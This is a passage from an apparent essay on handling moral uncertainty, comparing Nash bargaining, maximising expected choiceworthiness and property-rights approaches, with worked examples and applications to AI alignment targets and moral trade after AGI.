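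Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the rule give satisfactory verdicts. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it means the rule can't settle a dispute about which verdicts are satisfactory.

Using each theory's worst result also brings back a problem with normalised MEC. In the grant-maker's case, adding the rat study lowers the worst result on the all-species theory from 10 to −50, and the bargain switches from the disease programme to cash transfers. As with normalised MEC, ignoring Pareto-dominated options fixes this case but not every case like it.

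Bargaining is less vulnerable to fanaticism than MEC. If View 2 had a weight of 0.01 and Z were unavailable, it would get one percent of the stock, however high the stakes were on that view. But this result depends on the disagreement point too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with a tiny weight can determine the outcome completely if disagreement would be far worse than any option on the dominant theory and hardly worse on the minor one. Suppose failure to agree is worth −400 on View 1 and 1 on View 2, where X is also worth 1 on View 2. Disagreement is now so bad on View 1 that the bargain gives the whole stock to Y, even though View 2 has a weight of only 0.01.

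For one person, this is a reason to avoid strange disagreement points. In a society, the disagreement point may be what would actually happen if bargaining failed. A small group that could cause a catastrophe, and whose moral view gave it little reason to object to one, would have this kind of bargaining power.

### Splits and lotteries

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is torn between giving to fight poverty and giving to improve animal welfare. Many people in his position want to divide their money, and the Nash rule can justify this even when the value of each cause is linear in spending. In that linear case, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can justify dividing the money only when the two causes tie.

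The trouble is that the rule is just as happy for James to toss a suitably weighted coin and send all the money to one cause. Maximising the weighted product is equivalent to maximising

w₁ × log(CW₁(A) − d₁) + w₂ × log(CW₂(A) − d₂) + …

where the values of a lottery are its expected values on each theory. Because a logarithm rises ever more slowly, the rule is averse to leaving any one theory with a small expected gain. It has no aversion to a gamble that could turn out very well or very badly on *every* theory, as long as the expected gains are good.

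Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the bargaining rule captures what attracts people to splitting their donations, because those people would not usually be content to toss a coin instead. They think maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) handles the case better. On their view, either value is not linear in spending, in which case MEC may also recommend a split, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause.

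One defence is that if many donors toss coins, the total will be divided in roughly the right proportions anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this confuses moral uncertainty with the separate problem of coordinating many donors. The defence also does not help an assembly that allots the whole stock once. The assembly could break ties in favour of certainty, but a lottery that was slightly better on both views would still beat the sure split.

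### One decision at a time

A more damaging objection is that the verdict can depend on whether one treats several choices as one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their case "Two Binary Choices", Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, for which the donation matters much more, and in a common-sense theory, for which the killing matters much more. The values, with utilitarianism first, are:

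| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, with the worst undominated result for each theory as the disagreement point, she lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk. This outcome is worth 9 on each theory, because Jenny follows each theory on the issue where it has more at stake. If she bargains over the choices separately, there is nothing to trade, and the rule recommends a fair coin toss for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected value on each theory is 0.

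MEC gives the same answer whether the two issues are decided together or separately, provided the theories treat them as separable. Bargaining over everything at once would solve the problem in principle, but nobody can plan for every choice they will ever face. Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for the moral parliament, where narrow decisions miss good trades and a single decision about one's whole life is too complex to give guidance.

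Kaczmarek and colleagues answer with *decisionism*, the principle that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over all four and get the good compromise. She can't decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she needn't try. This gives a reason for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another, though they leave open exactly what being able to decide on a plan involves.

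Their discussion is about human agents, so applying decisionism to a post-AGI institution requires inference. With enough AI assistance, an assembly might be able to decide on a plan covering many star systems and thousands of years. Decisionism would then seem to require one enormous bargain, which could include trades that piecemeal decisions would miss. But decisionism would also make the right allocation depend on planning ability, so two assemblies with the same members and resources could reach different verdicts because one had better computers. An assembly could even change its verdicts by dividing its work among committees that can't make joint plans. A binding bargain would also lock in the weights that moral views happened to have when it was struck, which is worrying if people expect to learn more about ethics.

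### The argument from Harsanyi's theorem

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, argue that Nash bargaining is irrational when someone makes more than one decision. They use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that the decision-maker and each moral theory satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the decision-maker never goes against a preference all the theories share. Under these assumptions, the decision-maker's choices must maximise a weighted sum of the theories' values, with the same weights every time.

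Hänni and Popper give an example with two theories, which can be read as having equal credence, and a disagreement point of 0 on both:

- In the first decision, one option is worth 1 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2, and the other is worth 0 and 1. The Nash solution is an even lottery. This maximises a weighted sum only if the theories' units count equally, since otherwise one of the pure options would be better.
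- In the second decision, the first option is worth 2 on Theory 1 instead of 1. The solution is again an even lottery, but now it maximises a weighted sum only if Theory 2's units count double.

No fixed set of positive weights fits both choices. Choosing the two lotteries also has a practical drawback. Together they have an expected value of 1.5 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, while following Theory 2 in the first decision and Theory 1 in the second would yield 2 and 1, which is better on Theory 1 and no worse on Theory 2. Bargaining over both decisions together selects this combination, so the example is closely related to Jenny's case. Decisionism helps only when the person can foresee both decisions.

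The Nash rule breaks the independence axiom. Roughly, a lottery between two equally good options should be no better than either, but the Nash rule can prefer the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think this alone counts against the rule, because any genuine rival to MEC has to violate some axiom of expected utility theory. Satisfying Harsanyi's condition doesn't count for much either. Hänni and Popper note that My Favourite Theory satisfies it by giving one theory a weight of 1 and every other theory a weight of 0. The missed trades seem more concerning than the broken axiom.

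In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of lotteries and small worlds. The version published in 2024, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, concludes that bargaining is "not obviously superior" to MEC, but not clearly inferior either.

### Bargaining as a target for AI

An AI system that acts for a whole society needs a way to handle its members' moral disagreements. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine three current approaches: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback, and training on a written set of principles. They argue that none of these gives people good reason to accept a system's outputs on controversial moral questions.

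Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, considers what an AI system should aim for, given the danger that it might optimise for the values of only one part of society. Some proposals try to avoid this by aligning AI with the verdicts of a real or simulated moral parliament, whose members represent the views of the people affected. Others would have AI maximise expected choiceworthiness across society. Lloyd argues that both kinds of proposal have several serious problems, in particular that they fail to select attractive compromises when these are available, and defends a target based on bargaining instead.

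The assembly's case shows how this failure can happen. Under a simple majority vote with no negotiation, View 1's members choose X, even though Z is nearly as good for them and far better for everyone else. MEC chooses Z in the original table, but if Z were worth 3.3 on both views instead of 4, MEC would give X the whole stock, because X's expected value would be 3.4 and Z's 3.3. MEC would then choose Z only if View 2's units counted for between about 1.1 and 2 times as much as View 1's. Nash bargaining, with each view's worst outcome as the disagreement point, would still give Z about 94 percent of the stock.

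Newberry and Ord avoid this fault by recommending "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning. Without a deal, the assembly would choose between X and Y by lottery. That lottery is worth 3.4 on View 1 and 2.6 on View 2, so both sides would have reason to vote for Z. To stop options with little support from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord suggest that the imaginary delegates should negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes should then win. They acknowledge that real delegates would realize that there would be no lottery, so a real assembly would have to hold one or give the majority another reason to negotiate.

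Bargaining has an advantage over MEC when people may misstate their views, because claiming that everything matters ten times as much has no effect on the bargain. But people could still gain by understating how much they value the compromise. If View 2's members pretended that Z was worth only 2.1 to them, the bargain would move about 17 percent of the stock from Z to Y. This would raise the true value of the result from 4 to about 4.17 on View 2 and lower it to about 3.5 on View 1. An AI system that bargains on people's behalf would need some way to check what they tell it.

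*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model simulate the bargaining. The model lists everyone involved and the possible actions, including creative ones, then works out how rational parties seeking mutual benefit would negotiate. It must treat the result as the moral answer. This is much easier than writing down everyone's values, but the prompt doesn't specify what happens if the parties fail to agree, so the model has to supply an assumption that could decide the outcome.

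That assumption would matter a great deal in a post-AGI world. If View 1's members controlled the most capable AI systems and could seize the stock, a bargain that started from what each side could seize would give them everything. A fairer bargain has to start from what each side is entitled to, such as a share of the stock proportional to its weight.

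## Dividing resources between moral theories as property

Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Many people would split the money 60–40. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) calls this response *Proportionality*. A person divides their resources between theories in proportion to their credence in each, and uses each share as that theory recommends. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) usually gives everything to one cause, and Nash bargaining gives a 60–40 split only under certain assumptions.

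Some large donors already do something like this. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna entrusted with giving away billions of dollars, which set aside money for each of several "worldviews". But people also split money for bad reasons. Savers whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund do the reverse. Lloyd replies that the intuition in favour of splitting survives reflection better in the moral case than in the financial one. These savers are also responding to the number of funds on a list, whereas Proportionality divides resources according to credences, which don't change when someone founds another charity.

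Proportionality alone is too crude because it wastes money when two theories favor opposite outcomes, and it can't divide an all-or-nothing act such as a killing. Lloyd therefore treats the proportional split as a starting point from which the theories can trade.

### From shares to contracts

Property rights theory represents each moral theory by an imaginary agent who is certain that the theory is true and owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The agent can spend this share in any way open to the person, sell it, or sign contracts with the other agents. The appropriate choice is the combined result of the agents' spending after they have made their deals.

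The resources include time as well as money. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen is choosing a career and where to donate. On one of her theories, the world most needs people like her to research climate change, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. Each theory's agent starts with a share of her working hours and her wealth. The health agent might sell some of its hours to the climate agent for money, in which case Kathleen should do more climate research than under an even-handed split and donate only to global health.

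Contracts also let theories avoid wasteful conflicts. Suppose two equally credible theories control 100 units, and each unit can be put to one of three uses, with the same values as the options in the earlier Jackson case. Use A is worth 10 on Theory 1 and −10 on Theory 2, use B is worth 9 on both, and use C is worth −10 on Theory 1 and 10 on Theory 2.

If each agent spends its 50 units on its favourite use, the total is 0 on both theories, but if they agree to spend everything on B, the total is 900 on both.

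Agents can also trade across time. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person spends 100 units now and 100 later. Theory 1 has more at stake in the first decision and Theory 2 in the second. If the agents act separately, they get 750 each. If each gives the other its share of the decision that matters less to it, they get 1,100 each.

Often several deals would benefit everyone, so the theory needs a way to select one. Lloyd tentatively uses a method called *Position Maximin*. It considers only deals that leave no agent worse off than having no deal and that can't be changed to benefit one agent without harming another. An agent's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of these deals that the agent likes no more than that one, and the method selects the deal that makes the least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible. Unlike the Nash rule, this works for theories that only rank their options.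 But it requires a privileged way of counting deals, since measuring labour in hours squared instead of hours could change which deal is selected.

### Why a cautious theory keeps its share

Lloyd's rule and Nash bargaining can differ even when there is nothing to trade. Suppose the health theory in the opening example is risk-averse and values a share h of the money at √h, while the climate theory values the rest at 1 − h. If the disagreement point is a lottery with a 60 percent chance of giving everything to health, the health theory values it at 0.6. It would value a guaranteed 36 percent of the money equally, because √0.36 = 0.6.

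The health agent will therefore accept less than 60 percent to avoid the gamble, and the weighted Nash rule gives health only about half of the money. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, health gets about 43 percent. Under property rights theory, the health agent already owns 60 percent for certain and has no reason to give any of it up.

Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it dislikes risk. This is persuasive if √h describes only an attitude to gambles. But √h could also mean that additional health spending does less and less good. In that case, moving some money to the climate would do little harm according to the health theory, and it seems a weakness that property rights theory leaves the split at 60–40.

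### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues later developed the idea into *Moral Marketplace Theory*. This version keeps the initial shares but replaces Position Maximin with the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the gains. The disagreement point is the proportional split, and the gains have no exponents because the weights already determine the shares.

Their case "Procreation" shows how this works. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can divide her savings between a fertility programme, a contraception programme and malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares that go to each, the values are:

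- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Under simple Proportionality, one agent spends half of the money creating people and the other spends half preventing their creation, for a total of 0 on both theories. Neither agent would switch to nets on its own, because a unit spent on nets does less good by its theory than a unit spent resisting the other agent. If they contract to spend everything on nets, the total is 3 on both theories, and no other division of the money gives a higher product of the two totals.

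The contract changes if Jane's credences are unequal. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), an early version of the approach, suggests that a theory with nearly all the resources may prefer to act alone and let its rival slightly counteract it. With a credence of 0.9 in total utilitarianism, the proportional split is worth 8 on that theory, so its agent would refuse to put everything into nets. But a partial deal still benefits both sides. The formula gives about 78 percent to fertility, 22 percent to nets and nothing to contraception.

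In the assembly's case, the proportional split puts 60 percent of the stock into X and 40 percent into Y, which is worth 3.4 on View 1 and 2.6 on View 2. Without Z, neither side can gain from a contract, so the split stands. With Z, both can:

| Use of the stock | Gain on View 1 | Gain on View 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% X, 40% Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All Z | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 10% X, 90% Z | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
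| 10% Y, 90% Z | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The assembly should therefore put everything into Z. Position Maximin instead gives about 13 percent to X and 87 percent to Z. View 2 gains more from a deal, so it would accept a larger shift towards X than View 1 would towards Y, which puts the middle of the acceptable range on View 1's side.

If Z were worth only 3.3 on both views, View 1's members would reject a contract for Z alone, since the 60–40 split already gives them 3.4. The Nash formula would then give about 18 percent to X and 82 percent to Z. If Z were worth less than 3 on both views, no contract could benefit both sides, and the 60–40 split would remain.

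### Ignoring how much is at stake

Because shares depend only on credences, a theory can't gain influence by assigning enormous stakes to a choice. If someone has almost no credence in a religion, it gets almost none of their money, even if it promises to save souls from eternal torment. This also limits how demanding morality can be. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a duty to give away their spare wealth need only give about a tenth of it, though Kaczmarek and colleagues would also count giving all of it as appropriate if the person's other theory is indifferent.

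But sometimes the stakes should matter. Suppose a person moves their credence from one theory to an amplified version in which every difference between options is a hundred times as large. MEC would give the amplified theory much more influence, while property rights theory would give it the same influence as the original. Lloyd replies that stakes cannot be compared across theories. When people say that killing animals is far worse if animals have rights, Lloyd takes them to be comparing killing animals with some benchmark *within* each theory, such as killing a human.

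This is harder to accept when two theories differ only in whose welfare counts. Susan, the doctor with two dying patients, seems able to use a point of human welfare as a common unit. Lloyd replies that human welfare may matter more under the humans-only theory because nothing else matters under it. The reply shows that we don't have to accept the comparison, but not that it is meaningless. Lloyd admits to having no conclusive argument here, and mentions that someone might modify the rule to take account of such comparisons where they exist.

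Contracts provide limited sensitivity to stakes, since a theory can give up influence over minor choices to gain influence over major ones. In Plant's example, a theory that strongly condemns eating meat bargains with a utilitarian theory that doesn't, and the person orders the salad but does more charity work later. Such a bargain requires each theory to control something that matters to the other, and a theory that treats every choice as equally momentous would have little to trade away.

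### Choices that cannot be divided

When a choice can't be divided, Lloyd gives each agent a chance of deciding instead of a share. An agent whose theory has a credence of 0.4 gets a 40 percent chance of winning a lottery, and the winner picks the option. Before the draw, agents can trade their chances or agree on what the winner will do. If there are many indivisible units to allocate, each unit gets its own lottery, so the result approaches the proportional split as the units become smaller.

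This gives the right answer in Susan's case without comparing her theories. If her two agents don't agree, one would give the whole drug to Anne and the other would give it all to Charlotte. An even lottery between these outcomes is worth 25 on the humans-only theory and 75 on the other. Splitting the drug is worth 49 and 98 respectively, so both agents would sign a contract to split it.

When no such compromise exists, the lottery is more troubling. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' case "Trolley", someone can save two strangers by pushing a man called George in front of a runaway trolley. The person has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires the push and 0.9 in one that forbids it. The agents have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10 percent chance that the person should kill George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

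They therefore offer an alternative like Newberry and Ord's for the moral parliament, in which the person takes the option most likely to win if chance would still decide the matter after bargaining. George then survives. They argue that a theory of appropriate action should recommend a definite plan, but they leave open which version is better. Where no contract is possible, though, the alternative amounts to choosing the option most likely to be right, no matter how serious the error might be. In an assembly, it would also let a 51 percent majority win every indivisible dispute that the parties couldn't settle by trade.

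### Learning more about morality and the world

If influence depends on credences, it isn't obvious why the agents would ever want the person to study ethics. Plant imagines a philanthropist with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 who expects more study to bring them to 0.5 each. One agent would gain resources and the other would lose them, so they disagree about whether the philanthropist should study. The case is slightly odd, since someone who expects the evidence to move their credences to 0.5 should arguably have those credences already, but it raises the question of what moral information is worth.

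Lloyd answers that each agent is certain of its own theory and so expects inquiry to prove it right. Suppose an infallible oracle will name the true theory for w units before the two agents decide how to spend 100 units on A, B or C. Without the oracle, they will contract for B and get 900 each. With it, each expects to win control of all 100 units and get 1,000 − w. Both therefore favour consulting the oracle if it costs less than 100, as MEC also recommends. However, they agree only because each is certain of its own theory, and they can't all be right. Members of a real assembly who suspected their view might lose would have reason to oppose the inquiry.

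Contracts made under uncertainty cause a different problem, which Wei Dai raised in 2014 and restated in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). Suppose a person doesn't know whether the universe can support a vast amount of life or much less. According to total utilitarianism, almost everything at stake is in the vast universe. The agent representing total utilitarianism would therefore give up all its influence in a small universe for slightly more in a vast one, and the other agents would accept. The person then learns that the universe is small. If the contract is binding, total utilitarianism should now have no influence on their choices, even though their credence in it hasn't changed. Dai grants that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject this conclusion.

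Lloyd's rule avoids it by replacing the agents' old contracts with those they would have made if the person had always had their present evidence. If the agents had known that the universe was small, the total utilitarian agent would never have sold its influence there. Lloyd treats changes in credence the same way, so a person isn't governed by the "dead hand" of beliefs they have abandoned.

This seems right for one person, but it undermines insurance. In one of Lloyd's examples, the agents for two equally credible theories control 100 units now, with a 20 percent chance of another 100 later. One of the later uses would be a disaster according to Theory 1. Its agent lets Theory 2's agent direct all the present spending in return for a promise that about 75 of the later units will go to the safer use. If the later units do arrive, Lloyd's revision reduces this to about 55, which is what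 the agents would have agreed to had they known the units would arrive. Theory 1's agent has then given up its share of the present spending for less protection than it was promised. On Lloyd's figures, the expected value on Theory 1 is about −33, compared with 0 if the agents had never traded and 36 if they had kept to the contract.

Lloyd stipulates that the imaginary agents expect full enforcement, so they sign anyway, but real people who knew the rule would not sign. A society that wanted its members to insure one another would have to enforce contracts even after the facts are known, and would then face Dai's puzzle again.

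### Moral trade after AGI

*Moral trade* is exchange between people with different moral views. Someone who cares about recycling might stop littering if a neighbour who cares about litter starts recycling. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that such trades could be enormously valuable in a post-AGI world. For example, people with common-sense values might be content with the Milky Way while total utilitarians settled all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one had started out much smaller. Superintelligent AI could also make it easier to enforce contracts and to find deals that people would otherwise miss.

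Trade between moral views works well when people value different places or times, or when a single use of resources is good on several views, such as creating beings who are both blissful and wise. It works less well between views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources, because people who hold such a view are likely to want every galaxy used for their own very specific purpose. Both views in the assembly's case are of this kind, so it may be optimistic to assume that a use like Z would achieve four-fifths of the maximum value on each.

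Threats could destroy much of the value of trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares about them. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who make them.

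Suppose the assembly can't use Z, but there is a use W, worth −10 on View 1 and 0 on View 2. If View 2's members can credibly threaten to spend their 40 percent on W, disagreement is worth −1 on View 1 and 0.6 on View 2. The Nash formula now gives Y 70 percent of the stock, although View 2's members own only 40 percent of the stock. A society that divides resources as property therefore has to prevent owners from using their shares to make such threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system able to do this would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

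Even without threats, private ownership can leave valuable things unfunded. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about other people's simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switched, there would be a million galaxies of flourishing civilisations, which each person would value a thousand times as much as their one galaxy of simulations.

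The agents in Lloyd's model would sign this contract, but in a real society each owner would prefer that only the others sign. Davidson and colleagues find it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that solve this problem. They favour spreading power widely while allowing a government to tax people for goods they vote for. Such a tax would limit the owners' control over their shares, and it wouldn't help if people devoted a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared goods whatever those goods cost.

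### First shares and common rules

One person's credences determine the initial shares, but a society has no such starting point. It could give everyone an equal share, recognise existing wealth, or reserve shares for future people and for AI systems that might have interests. The resulting contracts would be very different in each case, and trading can't correct an unfair start, because nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off than their initial share.

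Owners also care about what others do with their property. Lloyd compares moral disagreement to a dispute over gossip, in which someone who knows embarrassing facts about a neighbour has the right to share them and the neighbour can pay for silence. This arrangement is less appealing if one group wants to create digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and another considers that an atrocity. The second group would have to pay the first not to create them, unless it held a veto, in which case the first would have to pay for permission. Leaving such questions to a majority could be worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority might ban things that matter enormously to a minority and hardly at all to anyone else. The formula for selecting a contract works equally well whatever rights owners start with, so the assembly would have to decide what owners may do with their shares before distributing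 them.
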